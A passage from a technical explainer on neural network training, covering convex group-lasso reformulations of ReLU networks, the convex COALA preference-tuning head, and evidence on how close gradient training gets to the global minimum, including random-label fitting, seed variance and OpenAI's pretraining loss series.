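Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, makes the link to the lasso more precise. In the example above, drop the penalty and start at u = v = √ε for a tiny ε. With very small steps, b = uv changes at the rate 2b(3 − b). While b is tiny it grows like ε·e^(6t), so it stays near zero until about t = log(1/ε)/6 and then quickly rises to 3. The average of b from the start of training to a later time t is therefore about

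3 − log(1/ε)/(2t)

This is the lasso solution for λ = log(1/ε)/(2t), so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. Berthier proves that the same holds with many coefficients as ε → 0, provided that each lasso coefficient divided by λ only rises or only falls as λ decreases. Otherwise the averaged coefficients are only approximately optimal. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with n = 3 and p = 4. In the plotted examples where it failed, the lasso objective was still less than 4% above its minimum.

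Adding layers changes which solution training selects. Zhao and colleagues prove that a deeper diagonal network started from tiny weights minimises a weighted sum of absolute coefficients. A coefficient's weight in this sum depends on the relative sizes of the network's initial weights and can differ between positive and negative values. For example, if a coefficient's three factors start in the proportions √2, √2 and 1, its weight in the sum is π/4 when it ends up positive and 3π/4 when it ends up negative. The weight is larger for a negative value because the product of the factors starts out positive and has to pass through zero.

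Diagonal networks can represent only linear functions, so they can't fit any function that the lasso can't. According to Berthier, nobody knows how to describe the corresponding preference in more complex networks. The effect of explicit weight decay, however, carries over to ReLU networks.

### A lasso over all possible hidden units

A ReLU unit contributes a·max(0, wᵀx) to the prediction. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves this unchanged, but it changes the penalty ½(‖w‖² + a²). The smallest penalty is |a|‖w‖, which requires the two layers to be balanced, with |a| = ‖w‖. We can therefore rescale every w to length 1 and replace weight decay by

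λ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)

Training is now a lasso on the second-layer weights. Its predictors are the outputs of all possible hidden units, one for each direction w, so there are infinitely many.

Bengio and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2005. Zeger and Pilanci explain that it is convex in the second-layer weights when every possible unit is available, and that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 units. Bengio and colleagues proposed adding one unit at a time, choosing the unit that most improves the objective and then refitting the second layer. For the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, this method reaches a global minimum after at most n + 1 additions. But finding the best unit to add is itself a nonconvex problem, and it is hard when p is large.

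### Pilanci and Ergen's theorem

Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that a finite convex problem is enough to train the network. Their main idea is that hidden units can differ in only a limited number of ways on a given dataset.

1. List the activation patterns, which are the divisions into active and inactive observations described earlier. Let D be the n-by-n diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active observation and a 0 for each inactive one. The unit's outputs on the data are then DXw. As w varies over all directions, only finitely many patterns D₁, …, D_P occur.
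2. Describe the weights that produce each pattern. They satisfy xᵢᵀw ≥ 0 for the active observations and xᵢᵀw ≤ 0 for the others. These constraints are linear, and so are the unit's outputs as long as w satisfies them.
3. Merge units. Suppose several units have the same pattern and second-layer weights of the same sign. Replace them by a single vector, the sum of |a|w over these units. It satisfies the same constraints and gives the same predictions. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most the sum of the separate penalties |a|‖w‖.

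Each pattern g therefore needs at most two vectors of p coefficients, u_g for units with positive second-layer weights and v_g for units with negative ones. The training problem becomes to minimise

½‖y − Σ D_gX(u_g − v_g)‖² + λ Σ (‖u_g‖ + ‖v_g‖)

subject to the linear constraints from step 2. This is a group lasso. It penalises the length of each vector, without squaring it, and so it can set whole vectors to zero. If every vector had a single coefficient, the penalty would be the ordinary lasso penalty.

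Recovering the network is simple. Each nonzero u_g becomes a hidden unit with

w = u_g/√‖u_g‖ and a = √‖u_g‖

For v_g the formulas are the same, except that a is negative. The two layers are balanced, and the unit's weight decay is (λ/2)(‖u_g‖ + ‖u_g‖) = λ‖u_g‖, which matches the convex objective. (Zeger and Pilanci leave out the factor ½ in their weight decay, which would double λ in the convex problem.)

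The equivalence requires at least as many hidden units as there are nonzero vectors in some solution of the convex problem. A width of n is always enough because, once we fix the directions of the optimal vectors, choosing their lengths is a lasso problem with non-negative coefficients, and some solution has at most n nonzero lengths. The theorem is therefore compatible with Froese and Hertrich's hardness result for narrower networks.

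Pilanci and Ergen originally derived the convex problem from duality. As for the lasso, a vector θ of length n gives a lower bound of yᵀθ − ½‖θ‖² on the objective, this time if

|θᵀmax(0, Xw)| ≤ λ for every w of length at most 1

There are infinitely many of these conditions, but the patterns reduce them to a finite number of convex problems. For each pattern, one maximizes |θᵀD_gXw| over the vectors w of length at most 1 that satisfy the pattern's constraints. The best lower bound equals the minimum of the training objective, so a duality gap of zero can certify that a network is globally optimal.

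### An example with three observations

*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) illustrates the theorem with three observations whose predictors are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). The first two lie in the same direction from the origin, so every hidden unit is active for both or for neither. Only four of the eight conceivable activation patterns therefore occur: a unit can be active for all three observations, the first two, the third alone, or none. The last pattern contributes nothing, and the other three have two vectors each, which makes six vectors with two coefficients each.

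Ergen and Pilanci leave the outcomes unspecified. Suppose they are 4, 2 and −3, and λ = 1. Only two of the six vectors are then nonzero at the solution:

- u = (0, 1), for the first two observations, predicts 2 and 3.
- v = (1.586, −1.586), for the third observation, predicts −1.586.

The residuals are 2, −1 and −1.414. Half the sum of their squares is 3.5, and the penalty is 1 + 2.243, so the objective is 6.743. With the residuals as θ, the condition above holds for every w, and the lower bound is also 6.743, so no network of any width can achieve a lower objective.

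The corresponding network has two hidden units. The first has w = (0, 1) and a = 1, and the second has w = (1.059, −1.059) and a = −1.498. The second unit must stay inactive for the first two observations, and the shortest weight vectors that do this point along (1, −1). A prediction of size 1 for the third observation therefore adds √2 to the penalty instead of 1, so its residual is −√2.

### The number of activation patterns

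If X has rank r, the number of patterns is at most

2[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1)] ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For data with no special alignments, the sum on the left is the exact number. For n = 1,000 the two expressions give:

| Rank of X | Sum | Simpler upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4×10⁹ |
| 10 | 5×10²¹ | 4×10²⁵ |

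At rank 3 the convex problem has up to 6 million coefficients, which a computer can store, but at rank 10 the problem is too large to store. If p ≥ n and the rows of X are linearly independent, all 2ⁿ patterns occur, which is about 10⁶⁰ for n = 200. Ridge and lasso have only p coefficients for the same data.

For a fixed rank, the theorem is still a large improvement on exhaustive search. With n = 100, two predictors and a constant term, there are about 9,900 patterns, so the convex problem has about 59,000 coefficients. For a network with ten units, the exhaustive search described earlier would require solving about 10⁴³ convex problems. The group lasso avoids this because it lists the patterns of a single unit rather than every combination of patterns across units. However, it does not let the user limit the width to ten units.

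Ergen and Pilanci bound the running time of standard interior-point solvers by a constant times p³r³(n/r)^(3r). This bound is polynomial in n when the rank r is fixed, but exponential in p when r = p. They note that the exponential dependence is unavoidable unless P = NP.

Zeger, Wang and colleagues prove in *A Library of Mirrors* that, with one predictor, the problem reduces to an ordinary lasso if the network's constant terms are not penalized. This lasso uses only 2n fixed features, max(0, x − xᵢ) and max(0, xᵢ − x) for each observation xᵢ. For n = 1,000 that is 2,000 features, few enough for LARS to compute the networks for all values of λ in one run. The theorem also shows that at least one optimal network changes slope only at the observed values of x.

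### Sampling the patterns

For larger problems, practitioners use only some of the patterns. The simplest method is to draw random vectors w, record the pattern of each, and solve the group lasso with the patterns found. In the three-point example, the two rarest patterns each have probability 1/8, and 48 draws find all four patterns with probability at least 99%. To find all P patterns with probability at least 1 − δ, about log(P/δ)/p draws are enough, where p is the probability of the rarest pattern. Since p is at most 1/P, finding every pattern takes at least on the order of P draws, so an exact solution still takes exponential time with sampling.

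With fewer patterns, the guarantees are weaker. Zeger and Pilanci cite Kim and Pilanci's proof that, for random data, sampling about (n/p)·log n patterns brings the objective within a factor of order √(log n) of the minimum. For n = 1,000, √(log n) is about 2.6, before any constant factor, so the theorem allows an objective well over twice the minimum.

Another method from Ergen and Pilanci lists only the patterns of the best rank-k approximation to X. If the loss is the unsquared length of the residual vector, the objective is at most (1 + σ/λ)² times the minimum, where σ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards. This bound is useful when σ is small compared with the penalty weight λ. With σ = λ/10, the objective is at most 21% above the minimum. In one of their tests, σ was 1 and λ was 0.1, so the guaranteed factor was 121, although the actual results were closer to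 the minimum.

Ordinary training can also supply the patterns. Ergen and Pilanci prove that any stationary point of the network objective is a global minimum of the group lasso restricted to that network's own patterns. At a spurious local minimum, the network's weights are therefore optimal for its patterns, but any network with a lower objective has patterns that this one lacks.

The choice of patterns matters greatly in practice. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, trained networks with 100 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of data. They then kept a random half of each network's patterns, allowed both signs for each pattern, and solved the convex problem. The table gives the average change in the training objective compared with SGD, where a negative number is an improvement.

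| Dataset | Random half of the patterns | All 100 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| servo | −14.0% | −23.7% |
| machine | −5.6% | −9.7% |
| solar | +3.2% | −3.8% |
| rastrigin (artificial) | +13.1% | −3.9% |
| wine | +75.6% | −1.6% |

The solver found the global minimum of the convex problem in every column, but with half of the patterns this was often worse than the network SGD had found. Using all 100 patterns with their original signs removes this risk, because the SGD network is then one of the candidates. If SGD had reached exact stationary points, the convex problem could not have improved on them, so the gains in the last column suggest that SGD stopped early. Zeger and Pilanci review other tests in which convex solvers with sampled patterns reached lower objectives than SGD.

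### Deeper networks

Depth complicates the penalty first. If a coefficient is a product of three weights instead of two, the smallest weight decay for a given product b is

½(u² + v² + w²) = (3/2)|b|^(2/3)

The right side is not convex in b, so ordinary weight decay on three layers leads to a nonconvex version of the lasso. Penalising cubes instead of squares restores convexity, because the smallest value of ⅓(|u|³ + |v|³ + |w|³) when uvw = b is |b|. Zeger and colleagues use this kind of penalty for their deeper ReLU networks, with a power equal to the number of layers.

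The architecture is a further obstacle, because most convex formulations for deep networks apply to parallel networks, which add up the outputs of separate subnetworks. Each subnetwork can then be treated like a single hidden unit in the two-layer theorem. In a standard deep network, the units in each layer share the outputs of the previous layer, so the prediction does not split into separately penalised parts. Zeger and Pilanci report that, with suitable penalties, the dual of a parallel network has the same optimal value as the training problem. For standard networks of three or more layers, the same construction leaves a gap between these two values, even if the units are linear. The dual still gives a lower bound on the training objective, but this can stay below the minimum however long the solver runs.

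Training a three-layer parallel ReLU network can be written as an explicit group lasso problem. The penalty multiplies the network's weights along each path from input to output, adds the squares of these products within each subnetwork, and takes the square root. The convex problem needs a group of variables for each combination of first-layer and second-layer patterns, so it is much larger than the two-layer version.

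The number of features grows with depth even when there is only one predictor. Zeger and colleagues study parallel networks whose subnetworks have one unit per layer. Two layers require features that bend at one observation. Three layers add ramps that rise between two observations and are flat elsewhere, which brings the list to about 4n² features. With four layers, features can also bend at 2xⱼ − xᵢ, the reflection of xᵢ across xⱼ, and the list has up to 16n³ entries, including duplicates. For n = 1,000, that is 2,000 features for two layers, about 4 million for three and up to 16 billion for four.

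### Convex problems over completely positive cones

Other exact convex reformulations avoid listing activation patterns, but they contain a constraint that is hard to check. Suppose we want to minimise the quadratic function zᵀQz, which may be nonconvex, over non-negative vectors z whose entries sum to 1. If we define the matrix Z = zzᵀ, the objective becomes linear in Z. We can then allow mixtures of such matrices without changing the minimum, since a linear function of a mixture is never lower than its lowest value on the matrices being mixed. The matrices that are sums of terms zzᵀ with non-negative z form the completely positive cone, which is convex.

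The new problem is convex and has the same minimum, but it is no easier to solve. Given a graph, let Q have a 1 on the diagonal and for every pair of vertices not joined by an edge, and 0 elsewhere. Motzkin and Straus showed in 1965 that the minimum is then 1 divided by the size of the graph's largest clique. Finding that size is NP-hard, so minimising a linear function over the completely positive cone is NP-hard in general. All the difficulty is in determining whether a matrix belongs to the cone.

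*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (Prakhya and Yurtsever, 2026) applies a generalised version of this idea to deep linear networks. The size of its convex problem depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, not on the depth or the number of observations. With ten inputs and one output, the problem involves a 364-by-364 matrix restricted to a cone over which optimisation is intractable in general. Yet a linear network with one output is a linear regression, which least squares solves easily. For several outputs, reduced-rank regression finds the optimum with standard matrix decompositions. Prakhya and Yurtsever acknowledge that their reformulation is mainly of structural interest.

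In *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) exactly reformulate the training of networks of any depth whose weights come from a finite list of values. They state that this does not remove the combinatorial hardness. In practice, they split the problem by observation, solve the hard steps with an optical computer called a coherent Ising machine, and round the result to permitted weights. One network trained this way reached 94.95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with about 1.1 bits per weight. The split problem gives only a lower bound on the exact minimum, so this accuracy does not prove that the weights are globally optimal.

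### A convex head on a language model

Another option is to keep most of a large network fixed and train only a small part of it by convex optimisation. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) does this with COALA, a method for preference tuning. Preference tuning uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses to make a language model's answers more like the ones people prefer. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model's own weights, which is a nonconvex problem.

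COALA freezes the language model and uses its internal outputs as fixed features for a two-layer ReLU network, called the head. Training has two phases:

1. Fit the head with the group lasso, using a random sample of activation patterns. The solver alternates between a least-squares problem and a step that shrinks whole groups of coefficients, and its error falls in proportion to 1/k after k iterations.
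2. Freeze the first layer of the head and refit the second layer to the preference pairs. The hidden outputs are now fixed features too, so this is a logistic regression and therefore convex.

The solver can approach a global minimum in each phase, but the two phases together are not guaranteed to reach one. The first phase's solution is optimal only for the sampled patterns, and the second phase keeps the first layer fixed, even if a different one would fit the preferences better.

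Feng and Pilanci tested COALA on models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, another language model judges whether a response is better than a reference response. These are the win rates, adjusted for response length, for Llama-3.1-8B after tuning on three datasets:

| Training data | COALA | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversations | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.6% | 21.8% |
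| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | 20.6% | 18.9% |

COALA also had the highest adjusted win rate for the other two models, although for Mistral-7B its lead over DPO on two datasets was smaller than the variation between runs. In a blind survey of 107 people, COALA's responses won 39.1% of the comparisons on the tutoring data and DPO's won 28.8%. For film reviews the figures were 42.7% and 24.8%.

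COALA reduced computation more than it improved quality. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the tutoring data took 17.6% of the computation that DPO needed, and COALA ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Much of this reduction probably comes from freezing the language model's 8 billion weights. The main comparison doesn't include a head trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same frozen features, so it can't show how much convexity contributes.

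Freezing the model also limits what COALA can learn. Feng and Pilanci expect it to fall behind full fine-tuning when a task requires deep changes in how the model generates text, or when the features lack the information that separates good responses from bad ones, as may happen with subtle differences in creative writing. The convexity guarantee applies to the head's preference scores, which predict which of two responses people will prefer, but not to the language model's own probabilities for complete responses.

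## How close to the global minimum does training get in practice?

Training often comes very close to the global minimum when a network has many more weights than observations and its objective has no penalty. With weight decay, it is usually impossible to tell how close training gets, because nobody knows the minimum. In Yin and Lesage-Landry's tests on small datasets, a convex solver reached an objective 2% to 24% lower than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had. The gap is also unknown for large language models.

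### Fitting random labels

Squared error is never negative, so a network that fits every training observation exactly is at a global minimum, and one with a training loss of 0.01 is at most 0.01 above the minimum. Neither conclusion relies on convexity or duality.

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the observations. This loss can approach zero but not reach it, because the probabilities stay below 1. If the scores for two classes are 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Multiplying the output weights by 10 changes the scores to 10 and 0 and the loss to 0.00005. For any network with a training accuracy of 100%, multiplying the output weights by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, although the loss before this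 rescaling may be well above zero.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) used this kind of evidence in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained four networks by SGD without weight decay. For comparison, the last column gives the same networks' error on new photographs after training on the true labels, where all reached zero training error.

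| Network | Weights | Training error, random labels | Test error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 0% | 14% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 0.18% | 24% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 0% | 48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 0.66% | 49% |

Random labels have no pattern, so the networks could fit them only by memorising individual images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. This result doesn't show how close training came to the global minimum, because we don't know whether a better fit existed.

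For extremely wide networks, zero training loss is weak evidence that SGD trained the hidden layers well. Lederer (2020), in *Optimization Landscapes of Wide Deep Neural Networks Are Benign*, shows that in a wide enough network without a penalty, we can fix almost any weights in the inner layers and still reach a global minimum by fitting only the last layer, which is a convex problem. The theorem requires every hidden layer to have at least 2(n + 1) units per output, or about a million units per layer for CIFAR-10, which has ten outputs.

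The networks in the table were far narrower, and training only the last layer would not have fitted the random labels. Any two of the ten random classes together contain about 10,000 images, but a linear classifier with 512 fixed features and a constant can normally separate only about 1,000 randomly labelled observations into two classes, a limit that Thomas Cover derived in 1965. SGD must therefore have changed the hidden layers substantially. Networks this narrow may still be hard to train on some datasets, as the NP-hardness results allow, but evidently not on natural photographs with random labels.

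*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) later compared how networks learn random and true labels. It found that networks learn simple patterns before memorising, and that suitable regularisation, such as randomly switching off units during training, can make random labels harder to fit without worsening predictions on real data.

The certificate no longer works with weight decay, because the minimum is then normally above zero. In the earlier example with one observation, outcome 3 and λ = 1, the global minimum was 2.5, with 0.5 from the squared error and 2 from the penalty. A perfect fit is not optimal there, because its objective is at least 3. Someone who reaches 2.5 cannot tell from that number alone whether training has reached the global minimum or is stuck above it.

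Zero is still a valid lower bound, but it is often loose. Suppose a network fits its data perfectly and the weight decay penalty adds 0.05 to the objective. The objective is then at most 0.05 above its minimum, but another perfect fit might have half the penalty. Even without weight decay, the certificate fails if identical inputs have different outcomes or the network is too small to fit the data.

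### Small problems with a computable optimum

For two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, the convex reformulation can provide the missing benchmark. Zeger and Pilanci review three comparisons of convex solvers with the usual methods, SGD and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Developers of the convex method ran these tests, so independent replications would be useful.

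The largest comparison uses datasets from the UC Irvine repository, a public collection of mostly small problems, and counts how many training problems each method solves to a relative accuracy of 10⁻³. For a minimum of 2.5, that means reaching 2.5025 or lower. For SGD and Adam, the experimenters tried three random starting points with each of seven step sizes and kept the best of the 21 networks. Zeger and Pilanci report that convex training reached a global optimum and did better on the training objective.

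They give the number of datasets as 400. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), which appears to be the original source, mentions more than 70, so the larger number may count several training problems per dataset. The paper concludes that the convex solvers were faster and more reliable than SGD and Adam. But a count of solved problems does not measure how far the other runs were from the minimum, because a run that ends 0.2% above it and one that ends 50% above it both count as unsolved.

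In the second comparison, the task is to predict the next voltage in an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the previous three, using 2,393 observations. SGD used batches of 100 and a grid of step sizes, and the plotted training curve covers 10,000 iterations, or about 420 passes over the data. The convex method reached a lower training objective and also predicted the test data better. Zeger and Pilanci show the gap only as a pair of curves and suggest that SGD can get stuck in local minima, but slow convergence could produce the same curves.

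Even with three predictors and 2,393 observations, the exact convex problem can have about 5.7 million activation patterns, and so about 34 million coefficients. If the solver uses only a sample of the patterns, its solution still corresponds to a real network, so its objective cannot be below the global minimum for sufficiently wide networks. If SGD ends with a higher objective than this solution, it is at least that far above the global minimum.

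Width can distort the measurement in the other direction. If the convex solution uses more hidden units than the SGD network, part of the gap comes from the network's size, not the training method. Zeger and Pilanci do not report the numbers of hidden units. Yin and Lesage-Landry's figures are less affected because the convex solver in those runs used only the SGD network's own 100 activation patterns.

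In the third comparison, networks forecast trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from 15 predictors: the volume, the return of the Dow Jones index and the volatility at each of the previous five time steps. They were trained on 4,276 observations and tested on another 1,770. SGD with momentum (which adds part of the previous step to the current one) and Adam gave results that varied across five random starting points. The convex solver's results did not depend on the starting point, and it had the lowest squared test error overall across the penalties tested.

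These are prediction errors, so they don't measure how far above the minimum of the training objective SGD or Adam stopped. Their variation shows that different starting points led to different networks. It doesn't prove that some runs missed the minimum, because, as with the lasso, solutions with the same training objective value can make different predictions on new data.

All three comparisons use two-layer networks on small datasets. They show that SGD and Adam can miss the minimum of a penalised objective even after some tuning, but deeper and wider networks may behave differently.

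### Language models across random seeds and optimisers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If every probability were one half, the loss would be 0.69.

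New text can usually continue in more than one way, so no model can predict every token with certainty. The lowest average loss any predictor can reach on new text is the entropy of the text, which is unknown for ordinary prose or code. A large enough model could go below the entropy on a fixed training set by memorising it, but the lowest training loss a given architecture can reach is also unknown.

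Researchers can still compare runs with each other. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) repeated training with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) varied the sample of training text between runs. The last column gives the standard deviation of the loss on held-out text.

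| Source | Model size | Training tokens | What varied | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million | Weights and order | 5 | 0.0082 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million | Starting weights | 5 | 0.0076 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million | Data order | 5 | 0.0072 |
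| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 6 billion | Weights and order | 5 | 0.0027 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 1 billion, repeated | Sample of text | 3 | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

These differences are tiny, since a change of 0.0082 in the loss changes the probability that a model gives to the correct token by less than 1% on average. With only five runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the first three rows are practically equal. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also found very little variation over five runs of a model with 111 million weights, except when training with a high, constant step size, where the loss sometimes jumped and did not always recover.

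Training runs can agree with each other and still be far from the global minimum. In the earlier example, a product of ten weights had to equal 1, and the objective was half the squared error. Every run that starts with weights near 0.1 still has an objective of almost exactly ½ after a million steps, although the global minimum is zero.

The same thing can happen with language models. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, runs with a batch size of 256 had an average loss of 3.040 and differed by no more than 0.006. With a batch size of 64 and a smaller step size, the same model reached an average of 2.977. The improvement is about 20 times the standard deviation of the batch-256 runs, so the model could do much better than their close agreement suggested. These losses were measured on held-out text after many passes over the training data, so part of the improvement may come from less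 overfitting rather than better minimisation.

The step size can keep training above the minimum even when the objective is convex. Suppose the objective is ½w² and each gradient estimate contains independent noise with variance 1. With a constant step size η, the weight never settles at zero, because each step adds new noise. The average objective levels off at

η / (2(2 − η))

which is about 0.026 for η = 0.1 and 0.0025 for η = 0.01. Training therefore usually ends with small steps, and *Straight to Zero* recommends reducing the step size linearly to zero.

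Comparisons between optimisers give similarly one-sided evidence. If one method reaches a lower training loss than another on the same model and data, the second was above the minimum by at least the difference, but the first may also be far above it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each separately because settings that suit one can work badly for another. The best alternatives reached the same loss as AdamW, the standard choice, about 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest. Many earlier papers had claimed larger gains, partly because their baselines were badly tuned. The rankings could also change late in training as the step size fell, so an early lead did not reliably predict a lower final loss.

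Runs with nearly equal losses can also end at different functions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined the predictions of models trained with different seeds and got a lower loss. Because cross-entropy is convex in the predictions, averaging the models' predictions cannot give a loss above their average loss, but it gives a lower one only if the predictions differ.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

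In November 2026 OpenAI released a rare series of losses for its own models from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to argue that AI developers should compare models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed pretraining losses for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months of the recent period, compared with about 0.07 over the previous three years.

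Each lower loss proves that the earlier models were not at the lowest loss possible on this code. It cannot show whether training now gets closer to the global minimum. We can split a model's loss into three parts:

- the entropy of the text,
- the further loss that remains even with the best possible weights for that model,
- the further loss because training did not find those weights.

Only the sum of these parts can be observed. A larger model can reduce the second part, because it can usually represent everything a smaller model of the same design can. A better optimiser can reduce the third, and better training data can also lower the loss on held-out code. OpenAI changed its models, data and methods together, so the series does not show how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of scale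 from the rest, though the distance to each model's minimum would still be unknown.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) gives one explanation for the bend in the curve. The bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so delayed research gains and a large increase in computation may have arrived together. This guess is plausible, though gw does not claim to be certain. It would explain the acceleration without any change in how close training gets to the minimum.

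The measurements may also have flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the losses for this. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is split. For example, a total loss of 700 on a text of 1,000 tokens averages 0.70, but if a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 0.78. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this change cannot by itself explain a bend in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the bend look sharper. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

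### Slow channels that look like minima

Training may not have reached a minimum of any kind even when the loss has almost stopped falling. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) describes long channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while some of the weights grow without limit. On the training curve, such a channel looks like a flat local minimum.

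A channel forms when two hidden units become more and more alike while their output weights grow in opposite directions. Let σ be a smooth activation function, and give the two units input weights w + εv and w − εv and output weights 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Together they output

[σ((w + εv)ᵀx) − σ((w − εv)ᵀx)] / (2ε)

As ε shrinks, this approaches (vᵀx)·σ′(wᵀx), where σ′ is the slope of σ. The limit is a linear function of x multiplied by a gate that depends on wᵀx. In general, the pair can only approximate this limit, so if the limit fits the data better than any nearby finite weights, training can keep improving the fit forever.

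A rough calculation shows why the improvement is so slow. The pair's output differs from the limit by an amount proportional to ε², and the remaining excess loss is normally proportional to ε² too. If A = 1/(2ε) is the size of the output weights, the excess loss is proportional to 1/A², and its slope with respect to A is proportional to 1/A³. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, A therefore grows in proportion to the fourth root of the training time, and the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√time. Reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as long as the training so far.

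Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks of various widths and depths from ordinary random starting points, mainly with softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU. The targets were a standard test function and random functions of varying roughness. They identified channels by large output weights, nearly identical input weights in at least one pair of units, and late training steps that changed almost nothing else. A substantial share of runs ended in channels on every dataset, and the share was higher for rougher targets. SGD and Adam also reached channels.

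The channels may do little harm, since their losses were similar to those of the ordinary local minima that other runs found. But both groups are places where training ended, so their similar losses do not show that either is close to the global minimum. Weight decay should stop the output weights from growing forever, because at some point the extra penalty outweighs the gain.

Martinelli and colleagues also looked for runs that ended with two hidden units having exactly the same input weights, which means a smaller network could compute the same function. When the units had no constant term, between 10% and 30% of runs ended this way, at points where small changes to the weights did not lower the loss. Adding constant terms removed nearly all of these points. Splitting a unit in two therefore often makes it possible to lower the loss further, as in the teacher–student networks, but this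 is not guaranteed.

### Training objective and prediction error

Reaching the global minimum does not guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks to zero error on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, but the networks' test errors ranged from 14% to 49%. With random labels, even a network that fit the training data perfectly could do no better than guessing on new images.

The same network can also have both good and bad global minima. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2020) showed this by training image classifiers first on random labels and then on the true ones. Without regularisation, the networks fitted the true labels but predicted new images much worse than networks trained on the true labels from the start. With regularisation, starting on random labels did not make the predictions worse. Lederer's theorem helps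 to explain why so many different minima exist. If almost any hidden layers allow a perfect fit, the training loss can be equally low for useful and useless ones. Lederer adds that minima with extremely large weights are likely to overfit.

Further training can increase prediction error, because the gap between prediction error and training error can grow by more than the training error falls. This also happens in convex problems. In the earlier ridge example with p = n = 100, reducing λ to zero minimised the training error but made the excess risk infinite.

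With a well-chosen penalty, a lower objective is more likely to mean better predictions, because a closer fit that needs much larger weights would not lower the objective. In the ECG comparison, the convex solver had both the lower objective and the better predictions. Objectives can be compared only at the same λ, because a smaller λ lowers the minimum whether or not the predictions improve.

When a language model trains on each piece of text only once, its loss on each new batch, measured before it learns from that batch, estimates its prediction error on similar text. Training loss and prediction error therefore normally fall together. If training repeats the same text many times, the model can memorise it, and only held-out text gives a reliable estimate.

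Raschka points out that even a low loss on held-out text shows only that a model predicts the next token well, not that it succeeds at tasks. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses although they were released almost three years apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress between them to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models.

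## What can networks learn that ridge and lasso cannot?

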